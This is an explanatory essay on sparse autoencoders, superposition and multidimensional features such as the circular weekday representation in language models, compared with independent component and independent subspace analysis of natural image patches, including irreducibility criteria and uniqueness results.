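# Group-sparse autoencoders and multidimensional features in neural networks, compared with independent subspace analysis of images

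## What do sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis look for?

Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA) both split vectors of numbers into simpler parts without using labels for those parts. ICA comes from signal processing, where engineers used it to separate mixed sounds and later to study photographs. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, in the 2020s. Both methods usually describe each part by a single direction, but some of what a network represents seems to need more than one. Several language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Group-sparse autoencoders, which switch sets of directions on and off together, are a recent attempt to capture each of these multidimensional features as a unit. They resemble a variant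 of ICA that researchers applied to images around 2000.

### Activations and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. In the small language model Pythia-70M, each activation in the residual stream, the running state that each layer takes as input and adds to, has 512 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in 512-dimensional space.

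It would be convenient if each of those numbers stood for one thing. Mostly they don't, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation on which most later work builds. On their account a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that direction need not line up with any neuron. An activation is then a sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The network also has more features than dimensions, which is what they mean by superposition. (They offer three working definitions of "feature" and commit firmly to none of them, a looseness that matters once features stop being single directions.)

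At most n vectors in n dimensions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so one active feature looks like weak activity in many others. If few features are active at once, the interference stays small and a nonlinear step can filter it out. Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They add that it is very unclear what generalises from toy models to real networks.

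*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that has two dimensions for colour and assigns red to (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue maps to (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue maps to the same point, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the second coordinate cancels. The point therefore doesn't determine the colour. Allowing at most two of the three primaries to be active removes the ambiguity, but the scheme can then no longer represent salmon.

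They also prove limits on this in a simplified model where each feature is either on or off. With d neurons and well-spread directions, a one-layer readout can recover exactly which features are on, for any combination of up to on the order of √d active features. If features switch on at random, the limit rises to about d/log n, where n is the total number of features. The total number of features can therefore be far larger than the number of neurons, provided that the number active at once is far smaller.

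### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn those directions, called a dictionary, from many activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this approach as classical sparse coding applied to a network's internal activations instead of images or audio, so the link to image research exists even when the directions are not grouped.

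An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it on the other side. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a middle layer wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be non-zero at a time. Each of these units is a latent. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation x into latent strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

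z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent: the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to how strongly it fires. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by a constant λ. Without the first term the encoder could produce tidy sparse codes that had nothing to do with the activation. Without the second it could use many small latents on every input. There is a loophole, since a longer decoder direction allows a smaller latent strength and so a smaller penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023),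 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, closed it by fixing the length of every direction.

The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features, an effect called shrinkage. Take a single latent whose direction has length one, and let s be the true strength of the feature, z the latent's estimate of it, and λ the weight of the penalty. The loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2 whenever s is larger than λ/2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found shrinkage in practice by fixing which latents were active in a trained autoencoder and refitting only their strengths. For the L1 autoencoder, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. For an autoencoder without the penalty, it left the average strength unchanged.

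That second autoencoder used TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted for the same reason. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Because k directly fixes the number of active latents, the loss needs only the reconstruction term. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. A low loss does not prove that the latents match the network's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but it would reveal no structure.

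### Independent component analysis

ICA starts from a different assumption about where the data came from. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, introduces it with a room in which music is playing while someone talks. Two microphones each record a different weighted sum of the two sounds, and the task is to recover the music and the voice from the recordings alone. In symbols,

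x = As

where x is the recording, s holds the unknown sources, and A is an unknown mixing matrix whose columns are the directions of the sources. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing one of them gives no information about the others, and that A is square and invertible.

Independent component analysis has to recover both A and s from x alone. Because A is square and invertible, each recording corresponds to exactly one set of sources, so it is enough to find A and then compute s = A⁻¹x. Finding A takes two steps, the first of which is called whitening. Any such matrix factors into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, A = UΣVᵀ. If each source is scaled to have variance one, the covariance of the data is UΣ²Uᵀ, which gives U and Σ but not V. Whitening undoes U and Σ by computing Σ⁻¹Uᵀx, which leaves data whose coordinates are uncorrelated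 and have equal variance.

After whitening, only the rotation V is unknown. In two dimensions, A has four entries and the covariance fixes three numbers, which leaves one angle. In d dimensions, d(d − 1)/2 numbers are left, or 130,816 when d is 512. ICA picks the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. For whitened data, this is the same as making the distribution of each coordinate as far from Gaussian as possible. Shlens demonstrates this by mixing a source with a two-peaked distribution and a source with a single-peaked one. When he tries the angles in turn, the measured dependence falls to zero at 45 degrees, the angle at which he mixed them.

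ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, because whitened Gaussian data look the same from every direction and no rotation is better than another. Even when ICA succeeds, the order, sign and scale of the components are arbitrary. Shlens also names two harder cases, one with more sources than measurements and one where a source lies on a curved surface. Language-model activations may well involve both.

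The colour example has too many sources to recover from the mixing matrix alone. The matrix for red, green and blue has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse, and even someone who knew it perfectly could not tell dark red from salmon. A sparse autoencoder handles this by assuming that few features are active, while ICA avoids the problem by allowing no more components than dimensions.

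### One direction for each feature

Despite these differences, both methods return a list of directions with a number attached to each. Cunningham and colleagues defined success as having a dictionary direction close to every true feature direction in the network. In the ICA model, each source can also only be a single number.

Cunningham and colleagues ran SAEs and ICA on the same activations, had a language model describe each direction, and scored each description by how well it predicted where the direction was active. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE directions scored well above ICA components, but by layer 4 the two were comparable. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, object that this comparison used an off-the-shelf ICA implementation that works poorly on language-model activations. They built a more stable version and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.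 For each ICA component, they found the closest public SAE direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions along the same line and 0 for directions at right angles. In the random samples they inspected by hand, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each of the three models, and individual similarities ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7.

The two methods agree only in part. Their differences are not enough to show that either is wrong, because an SAE has many more directions available, and Liu and Han also rescaled every activation to the same length before fitting ICA. They found that SAE latents tended to peak on one token, while ICA components often varied smoothly over a short span, such as the financial words around "bank". These results don't show whether a single direction was the right unit to look for.

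### Seven weekdays on a ring

Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they place the days of the week on a circle. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and give day α the coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), the days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, with Sunday next to Monday. The last column below gives each day's position along a single axis tilted by 10 degrees from the cosine axis.

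| Day | Cosine | Sine | Tilted axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.96 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.48 |

The cosine alone has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The tilted axis gives seven different values, but it puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which is not their order in the week. The values also identify the day only if every day appears at the same strength. A Monday at just under half strength gives 0.48, the same as a Sunday at full strength. When strength varies, identifying the day takes two coordinates, because together they give the angle, which does not change when the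 point moves closer to the centre.

ICA cannot split the ring into independent coordinates either. If the seven days are equally common, the cosine and sine are already uncorrelated and have equal variance, so whitening only rescales them. They are still far from independent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. Rotating the axes does not make them independent, because every value of one coordinate would have to occur with every value of the other. The days would then form a rectangular grid, which seven points can do only if they lie in a line. A sparse autoencoder can place several latents in the plane, perhaps one for each day, but its loss does not group those latents together.

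Engels and colleagues therefore restate the superposition hypothesis. In the original version, an activation is a sum of terms vf, where v is a direction and f is a single number. In their version, each term is Vf, where f is a short list of numbers and V is a matrix whose columns span a small subspace. For the weekdays, f has two entries and the subspace is a plane. Different subspaces must be nearly at right angles to one another, as single directions must be in the original.

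The plane and the ring are different, and a method may find one without the other. The plane is a flat subspace, and any two non-parallel vectors in it span it. The ring is a manifold, the curve within the plane on which the feature's values lie. Recovering the plane shows where in the network to look for the weekday, but it doesn't show that the days form a circle or reveal their order.

In the plane, the coordinates (−1.80, 0.87) and (−0.45, 0.22) both point towards Thursday, but the first has a length of 2 and the second a length of 0.5. This length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, is the group norm, and it measures how strongly "weekday" is present. The position within the group, here the angle, indicates which day it is. Rotating the axes of the plane changes both coordinates but not the norm, so one can measure the presence of the feature without choosing axes.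 However, a method that keeps only the norm loses the information about which day it is.

Around 2000, researchers working on photographs used the same separation in independent subspace analysis, which requires independence between groups of components but allows dependence within each group. Can methods built for groups of image filters recover features like the day of the week from a neural network's activations?

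## What did independent subspace analysis find in natural images?

Independent subspace analysis was a response to a shortcoming of ICA on photographs. Researchers cut the photographs into small square patches and treat the brightness values of each patch as one list of numbers. ICA then learns a set of filters from these lists. A filter is a grid of weights the same size as the patch, and its output is the weighted sum of the patch's pixel values. The learned filters look like short pieces of edge, each with a few light and dark stripes at one position and orientation. Their outputs are clearly dependent, although ICA is meant to make them independent.

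### Uncorrelated outputs that are still dependent

Whitening ensures that the filters' outputs are uncorrelated, but their sizes are often still related. A large positive output from one filter often makes a large output from another more likely, whether positive or negative. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, 2014) describes such outputs as uncorrelated signals whose squares are correlated. This dependence is called energy correlation because the square of an output is also known as its energy.

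A better algorithm would not remove the dependence that remains between ICA's outputs. The rotation that ICA chooses has only finitely many adjustable numbers, but independence requires every function of one output to be uncorrelated with every function of another, which is infinitely many conditions. These conditions can all hold only if the data are a mixture of independent sources, which photographs are not.

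A simple model reproduces the pattern. Suppose that two outputs are s₁ = d·u₁ and s₂ = d·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent with mean zero and variance one, and d is a factor that both outputs share. The outputs are uncorrelated, because u₁ and u₂ are. Their squares have covariance

cov(s₁², s₂²) = E(d⁴) − (E(d²))²

which is the variance of d², and so is positive unless d² is constant. If half the patches show sky, with d² = 0.2, and half show foliage, with d² = 1.8, the covariance is 0.64. Rotating the filters does not help, since the rotated outputs all carry the same d.

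Such a factor could plausibly come from lighting, because brighter light increases every contrast in a patch, or from large uniform surfaces, because they bring all the outputs close to zero together. An edge, however, would raise the outputs of only the few filters that match its position and orientation. The main dispute about independent subspace analysis is whether a patch needs many local factors like this or only one factor for the whole patch.

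### From single components to groups

Jean-François Cardoso proposed a grouped version of ICA in 1998 under the name multidimensional ICA. In his version, each independent part of the data is no longer tied to one direction but is a vector that can point anywhere in its own subspace:

x = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ

The vectors x₁ to xₘ are independent of one another, but the coordinates inside each may depend on each other in any way. Cardoso tried this model on electrical recordings from a pregnant woman, which mix her heartbeat with that of the foetus. Two dimensions for the mother and one for the foetus described the data well. The choice of axes within the mother's plane is arbitrary and does not change the vector her heartbeat contributes to the recording.

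Multidimensional ICA doesn't specify the form of the dependence within a group. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, specified it using the group norm. They looked for subspaces whose norms are as independent of one another as possible and treated each norm as the value of one feature. The number and size of the groups are fixed before training. With groups of four, for example, filters 1 to 4 form the first group and filters 5 to 8 the second. Training still determines which edges are grouped together, because it can learn any filter at any position.

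Let eₖ be the norm of the outputs in group k. In the model, the probability density of all the outputs satisfies

log p(s) = Σₖ h(eₖ²) + constant

for some function h. The density is a product with one factor for each group, so the groups are independent. Within a group, it depends only on the norm, which makes it spherically symmetric: every direction in the subspace is equally likely.

For groups of two outputs with h(u) = −√(3u), where u is the sum of the squared outputs, the density of a group is (3/2π)·exp(−√3·e), with e = √u. Each output has variance one. The outputs are uncorrelated, but their squares have a covariance of 2/3. The variance of the second output is 2/3 when the first is 0 and about 1.7 when the first is 2. As in photographs, a large output therefore makes another large output more likely without indicating its sign.

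To fit the model, one collects T whitened patches z₁ to z_T and looks for filters v₁ to vₙ, the rows of a matrix V, that maximise the log-likelihood

log L(V) = T·log|det V| + Σₜ Σₖ h( Σ (vᵢᵀzₜ)² )

where the innermost sum runs over the filters i in group k. The determinant term prevents a trivial solution. With the h above, smaller outputs always have a higher density, so shrinking all the filters towards zero would keep improving the second term. Halving every filter, however, lowers the first term by n·log 2 for each patch. The determinant also falls towards zero, and its logarithm towards minus infinity, if two filters become copies of each other.

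In practice, the data are already white and V is restricted to rotations, so the determinant term is zero. With this h, fitting the model then means minimising the sum of the group norms, which statisticians call the group-lasso penalty. Whitening fixes the average squared norm of a group of four at 4, so the norms cannot all shrink. A group can meet this constraint with a norm of 2 on every patch, which gives an average norm of 2, or with a norm of 4 on a quarter of the patches and 0 on the rest, which gives an average norm of only 1. The fit therefore favours groups that are inactive on most patches and strongly active on a few.

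Filters that respond to the same patches make a good group because their norm is close to zero on all other patches. If four filters instead respond to four different sets of patches, their norm is moderate on many patches.

Rotating the filters within a group does not change any of the norms, so it does not change the likelihood either. The four filters that a program returns for a group are therefore an arbitrary choice of axes. At best, the data determine only the subspace, and mathematicians later proved theorems about when they do.

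### The filters inside a group

Hyvärinen and Hoyer found that the groups learned from photographs were insensitive to small shifts and to phase, which is where the light and dark stripes of a pattern fall. They had announced the result in a shorter conference paper, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, which also introduced topographic ICA, a variant with the components laid out on a grid.

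A later run of the experiment used 50,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers each. It divided each patch by an estimate of its contrast, kept only the 256 directions in which the patches varied most, and whitened those. Dropping the other directions discards the finest patterns, which matters because a pattern as fine as the pixel grid has no well-defined phase. The model had 64 groups of four filters.

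All the filters in a group were active in roughly the same small region of the patch. They had similar orientations and stripe widths, but different phases and slightly different positions. When pairs of filters from the same group were compared, their preferred orientations were strongly correlated, but their preferred phases were unrelated. The relation between stripe widths was harder to see because most filters responded best to narrow stripes.

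The experimenters tested invariance with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. For each group, they started from the grating that produced the strongest response, summed over phases. They then varied the orientation, stripe width and phase one at a time and recorded the sum of the group's squared outputs. In the ten groups with the sparsest activity, this sum dropped sharply when the orientation or stripe width changed. Changing the phase had less effect. It hardly altered the response of some groups, but others still responded more strongly to certain phases.

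The flat response to phase means little by itself. Each filter's output varies as a sine wave with the phase of the grating, so the sum of several filters' squared outputs is usually fairly constant, even when the filters are random. But random filters would not all prefer the same orientation and stripe width, so the combination of a flat phase response with these shared preferences had to come from training on photographs.

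Independent subspace analysis could also have grouped filters with the same phase and stripe width but different orientations. Computer-vision researchers have long used such sets, called steerable filters. The norm of such a group would stay constant as an edge rotated. The model has no built-in preference for either arrangement, but from photographs it learned groups whose norm does not depend on phase. This suggests that filters that differ only in phase are active together more reliably than filters that differ in orientation.

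### Complex cells and the energy model

This result interested neuroscientists because the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what we see, contains cells of both kinds. Simple cells respond to an edge at a particular orientation and position, and reversing its light and dark sides can stop them from responding. Complex cells also prefer one orientation but respond to the edge whatever its phase. A single filter can't do this because its output changes sign when light and dark swap, so it must pass through zero at some phase in between.

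The standard account of complex cells, the energy model, adds the squares of two or more filters. The simplest version uses a quadrature pair, two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a wavelength apart. Let the filters be cos(2πx/8) and sin(2πx/8), with a wavelength of eight pixels, and present a grating of the same wavelength and phase φ:

cos(2πx/8 − φ) = cos φ·cos(2πx/8) + sin φ·sin(2πx/8)

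When the filters cover a whole number of wavelengths, the cosine filter responds only to the first term and the sine filter only to the second. With suitable scaling, their outputs are cos φ and sin φ. Moving the grating one pixel to the right increases φ by 45 degrees.

| Shift in pixels | Phase | Cosine filter | Sine filter | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
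| 2 | 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

Because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the sum of the squared outputs is the same at every phase. Doubling the grating's contrast doubles both outputs, and therefore the norm, at every phase. Turning the grating by 90 degrees brings both outputs close to zero. Real filters fade out towards their edges, so their sum of squares is only roughly constant, and a grating or edge that moves far enough leaves the filters' region. The shift invariance therefore holds only for small shifts, which makes it hard to tell apart from phase invariance.

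The outputs in the table move around a circle, like the coordinates of the weekdays in a language model, but here the angle gives the phase of a grating. Independent subspace analysis keeps both coordinates, so the phase can still be computed from them. But its density does not depend on the angle, so a regular arrangement of values around the circle does not improve the fit.

Independent subspace analysis took the sum of squares from the older energy model as an assumption. Hyvärinen and Hoyer found that, given this form of pooling, photographs alone determine which filters belong together. A later extension also learned the nonlinearity and the size of the groups from natural images. Squaring was the best nonlinearity, which supports the original assumption. Relatively large groups fitted best, and the likelihood was considerably higher than for a linear model without groups.

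### One shared contrast or many groups?

The most serious objection comes from measurements of how little ICA achieves on images. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge measured how much statistical dependence different sets of filters remove from about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, taken from photographs of natural scenes. Their baseline was whitening followed by a random rotation, which removes all correlations but does not use any other structure in the images. On grey-scale patches, the baseline removed 3.13 bits of dependence per component. ICA removed another 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of the total it removed. The share was 3.2% on colour patches, and it stayed small on larger patches. Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage had ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%, with the highest coming from the same colour photographs.

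They then tested the independence assumption directly by shuffling each ICA output across the patches, so that the first output might come from one patch and the second from another. This preserved each output's distribution but removed any dependence between outputs. When they converted the shuffled outputs into the outputs of random filters, the results were almost exactly Gaussian, as expected for sums of many independent numbers. On the real patches, the same random filters gave distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, so the ICA outputs of the real patches must depend on one another.

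Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a model in which whitened patches have a spherically symmetric distribution, so a patch's probability density depends only on the length of its vector. This is the density of independent subspace analysis with all the components in one group. The table gives the average number of bits per component needed to encode a patch under each model, where lower is better.

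| Model | Grey-scale patches | Colour patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| ICA | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| One spherical group | 1.65 | 1.67 |

The spherical model has two free parameters, while ICA on the colour patches has 10,440. It also has no preferred filters, since rotating them leaves every length unchanged. Eichhorn and colleagues conclude that edge-like filters are unlikely to matter much for removing redundancy from images. A single contrast factor, shared by the whole patch, might also account for most of the dependence that independent subspace analysis divides among dozens of groups. Their comparison doesn't settle this, because it has no model with several groups, and neither does the later extension of independent subspace analysis, because its reported gain was over a model without any groups. The extension also favoured large groups, which fits the objection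 fairly well, because more components share one factor in a larger group.

One reply is to remove the shared factor before looking for groups. Dividing each patch by its contrast reduces the energy correlations between ICA outputs but doesn't eliminate them, and the ICA filters look much the same as before. The run with 64 groups used patches normalised in this way. This division is crude, so some of the shared contrast probably remains, but it would affect all the filters in a patch together and give no reason to group those with the same orientation and position. If the distribution of whitened patches were exactly spherical, every rotation would fit equally well and the groups would be arbitrary, which they were not. A single shared factor can therefore explain a large part of the dependence, but not which filters belong together.

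*The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images* (Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues, 2014) gives more direct evidence against a single factor. The researchers applied two filters of perpendicular orientation across photographs. Pooled over a whole image, the pairs of outputs formed a roughly spherical cloud, consistent with the spherical model. In small neighbourhoods, they formed ellipses that differed in size, elongation and direction, whereas a contrast factor can change only the size. Where the image contained oriented structure, the ellipses were often close to a line because the two outputs were strongly correlated. The correlations were typically much weaker in noise images with the same frequency content, and the pattern also disappeared when the researchers scrambled the phases of the filters. The pattern therefore depends on both the oriented filters and the structure of real images.

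Hénaff and colleagues then reconstructed photographs from these local statistics. Reconstructions from the full covariances of only four learned filters were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Those from the variances alone were substantially worse, even with ten filters to keep the amount of information equal. This is evidence against the single contrast factor, but it is also a problem for independent subspace analysis, which describes a group by a density that is the same in every direction. Such a density may be accurate on average over many patches but miss the direction in which the outputs vary most at a particular place.

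The groups are not fully independent either. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, looked for structure in the outputs of modelled complex cells, each corresponding to the norm of one group. They found features that combine cells tuned to different stripe widths, which means the norms depend on one another. A sharp edge would produce this dependence, since it contains coarse and fine detail at the same place and orientation.

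In *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018) give an explanation that does not rely on contrast for why neighbouring filters should be active together. They place each learned element on a four-dimensional manifold whose coordinates are horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. An edge in a photograph rarely matches any one element exactly, so a few neighbouring elements become active and together approximate it. A patch with three edges has three clusters of active elements. On this view, the elements in a cluster depend on one another because they represent the same edge. However, the manifold is continuous and a fixed set of groups has to divide it somewhere, so the same edge will leave one group and enter the next as it drifts across a patch.

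## When is a feature truly multidimensional?

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding a plane in a network's activations doesn't prove that the network represents a two-dimensional feature. A language model might store a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, and these could be two separate features. Engels and colleagues wanted a test that would reject pairs like this but accept the circle formed by the days of the week. Their test depends only on how a feature's values are distributed.

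### Features that come apart

They define a feature as a function that assigns a short list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. The feature is active on those inputs, and only its values there count. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

Mixture: p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b)

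In a separable feature, the parts a and b are independent. In a mixture, δ(b) sets b to zero for a share w of the inputs, and q is a distribution over the remaining inputs, with no overlap with the first term. Engels and colleagues describe this as a and b never being active at the same time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud is separable. Its contours are ellipses, and aligning the coordinate axes with the axes of the ellipses makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which for a Gaussian also makes them independent. A one-hot code, which has one coordinate per category and sets only that coordinate to 1, is a mixture. If three breeds of dog have the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the third coordinate is zero for the first two breeds, and the first two coordinates are zero for the third breed.

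A uniform circle can't be separated into independent coordinates, and it isn't a mixture. Its coordinates cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated at every rotation, but they are not independent, because their squares always add up to 1 and so have a covariance of −1/8. The squared outputs of image filters, by contrast, have a positive covariance. The circle is not a mixture because any straight line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability.

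A feature can form a ring without being truly multidimensional. For example, a model might space the four seasons evenly around a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). One coordinate is always zero, so this feature is a mixture. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and another that separates summer and autumn from winter and spring. If the seasons are equally common, these coordinates are independent, so the feature is also separable. It can then be decomposed in either way, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

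The seven weekdays show that the formula for a mixture is looser than its verbal explanation, which says that a and b are never active together. To fit that explanation, every day would have to lie on one of two perpendicular lines. A line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon, so two lines cover at most four days, and the weekdays are not a mixture in this sense. They still satisfy the formula with w = 2/7, because a line through any two days holds 2/7 of the probability and misses the other five days. Taken literally, the formula makes every finite set of values in a plane a mixture, which is very unlikely to be intended.

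### The two indices

Real activations are noisy and never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each condition with a measure of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all the ways of splitting the feature. It is zero for a separable feature. In two dimensions a single angle fixes the split, so they try 1,000 angles. At each angle they sort the points into a 40 × 40 grid and compute the mutual information from the counts.

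The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all vectors v and numbers c. In two dimensions, v and c define a line, and the index is the largest share of points that a thin band around such a line can hold. At ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side to a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A higher value means that the feature is more of a mixture. Engels and colleagues search for the best band by gradient descent, which may stop at a band that isn't the best one, so the estimate can be too low.

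For a uniform circle of radius 1, a band through the centre is a poor choice. The root-mean-square distance from the line is √(1/2) ≈ 0.707, so the band covers distances up to 0.0707, and it holds (2/π)·arcsin(0.0707) ≈ 4.5% of the circle. Moving the band outwards helps for two reasons. The circle runs almost parallel to the band near its edge, and the band itself widens because the points are on average further from its line. The best position is where the outer side of the band just touches the circle:

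m + 0.1·√(0.5 + m²) = 1

The solution is m ≈ 0.887, so the band runs from 0.773 to 1 and cuts off a cap containing arccos(0.773)/π ≈ 22% of the circle.

For seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, the best band contains two, or 2/7 ≈ 29%. A band containing three would have to be at least 0.38 wide, and no band that reaches the points is that wide. The table gives the exact values of both indices for several distributions, each with equally common points.

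| Distribution | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 8% |
| Four points on a circle | 0 | 50% |
| Three points (one-hot code) | 0.92 | 67% |
| Twelve points on a circle | 1.58 | 25% |
| Seven points on a circle | 1.95 | 29% |
| Uniform circle | infinite | 22% |

In the last row, the points lie on a perfect circle, so knowing one coordinate exactly leaves only two possible values for the other. For continuous quantities, that is an infinite amount of information. The 40 × 40 grid reduces it to roughly 2.5 bits, and a finer grid would give more. The size of the separability index therefore depends partly on the bins and on the noise in the data.

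It is also unclear which index values should separate reducible features from irreducible ones. In tests on synthetic data, Engels and colleagues describe a cloud with a mixture index of 17.84% as unlikely to be a mixture and one with 25.90% as likely to be one. If they used ε = 0.1 there too, a perfect circle falls between the two, and seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle would wrongly count as a likely mixture. They describe a separability index of about 0.37 bits as medium for one cloud, but treat anything below 0.5 bits as small for two others. They acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective. The indices make more sense for comparing candidates, and they used them that way to rank clusters of an autoencoder's latents.

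A more basic problem is that the test result depends on the distribution of the feature's strength. Suppose a model represents a compass bearing as an angle θ, with all bearings equally common, and the strength r varies independently of the bearing with density r·exp(−r²/2). The coordinates r·cos θ and r·sin θ are two independent Gaussians, so the feature is separable, with an index of exactly zero, even though the angle still represents the bearing. Real strengths are unlikely to follow this density exactly, but the closer they come to it, the more a circular feature will look like two independent ones.

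### The same idea in independent subspace analysis

Independent subspace analysis already had a notion of irreducibility, because its users needed to know when to stop splitting the data into smaller parts. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Theis calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no lower-dimensional independent component. A full analysis is an invertible matrix that turns the data into independent, irreducible parts, which may differ in dimension.

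This definition made it possible to state what is unique, which Cardoso's original model did not do. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, proved uniqueness for a version in which only groups of sources are independent, but the results of that period required all the groups to have the same size. When data don't fit a fixed group size, the best available split depends on the algorithm. Theis later showed this by mixing a two-dimensional irreducible component with a one-dimensional one and running three standard ICA algorithms 100 times. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix, although two of the algorithms found the correct subspaces.

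When data with finite covariance is decomposed into irreducible parts of any size, the decomposition is unique except that parts of the same dimension can be reordered and any invertible linear map can be applied within a part. Any Gaussian components, which ICA cannot tell apart either, are grouped into a single block whose axes are arbitrary. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) identifies irreducibility as the key condition, and *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) gives a proof that assumes only finite covariance.

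For a ring of weekdays, the data determine the plane but not the shape inside it, because an invertible map can stretch the ring into an ellipse and change the angles between the days. Whitening restricts these maps to rotations and reflections, as in ordinary ICA, so the ring stays round.

In *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz formulate independent subspace analysis as finding the rotation of the whitened data that minimises the mutual information between the groups. With two groups inside a single feature, the minimum is the separability index. The separability condition therefore applies the same criterion to one feature at a time, except that Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts, and divide the feature by a single overall scale instead of whitening it.

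Whitening can change whether a feature counts as multidimensional. Suppose two independent features lie along directions 60 degrees apart, each with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. Together they fill a rhombus. Independent coordinates would fill a rectangle, so no rotation separates the features. They are not a mixture either, because no line has positive probability, so they count as one irreducible feature. Whitening would turn the rhombus into a square, and a rotation could then separate them. The problem is small if unrelated features lie almost at right angles, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, but some features in language models cluster.

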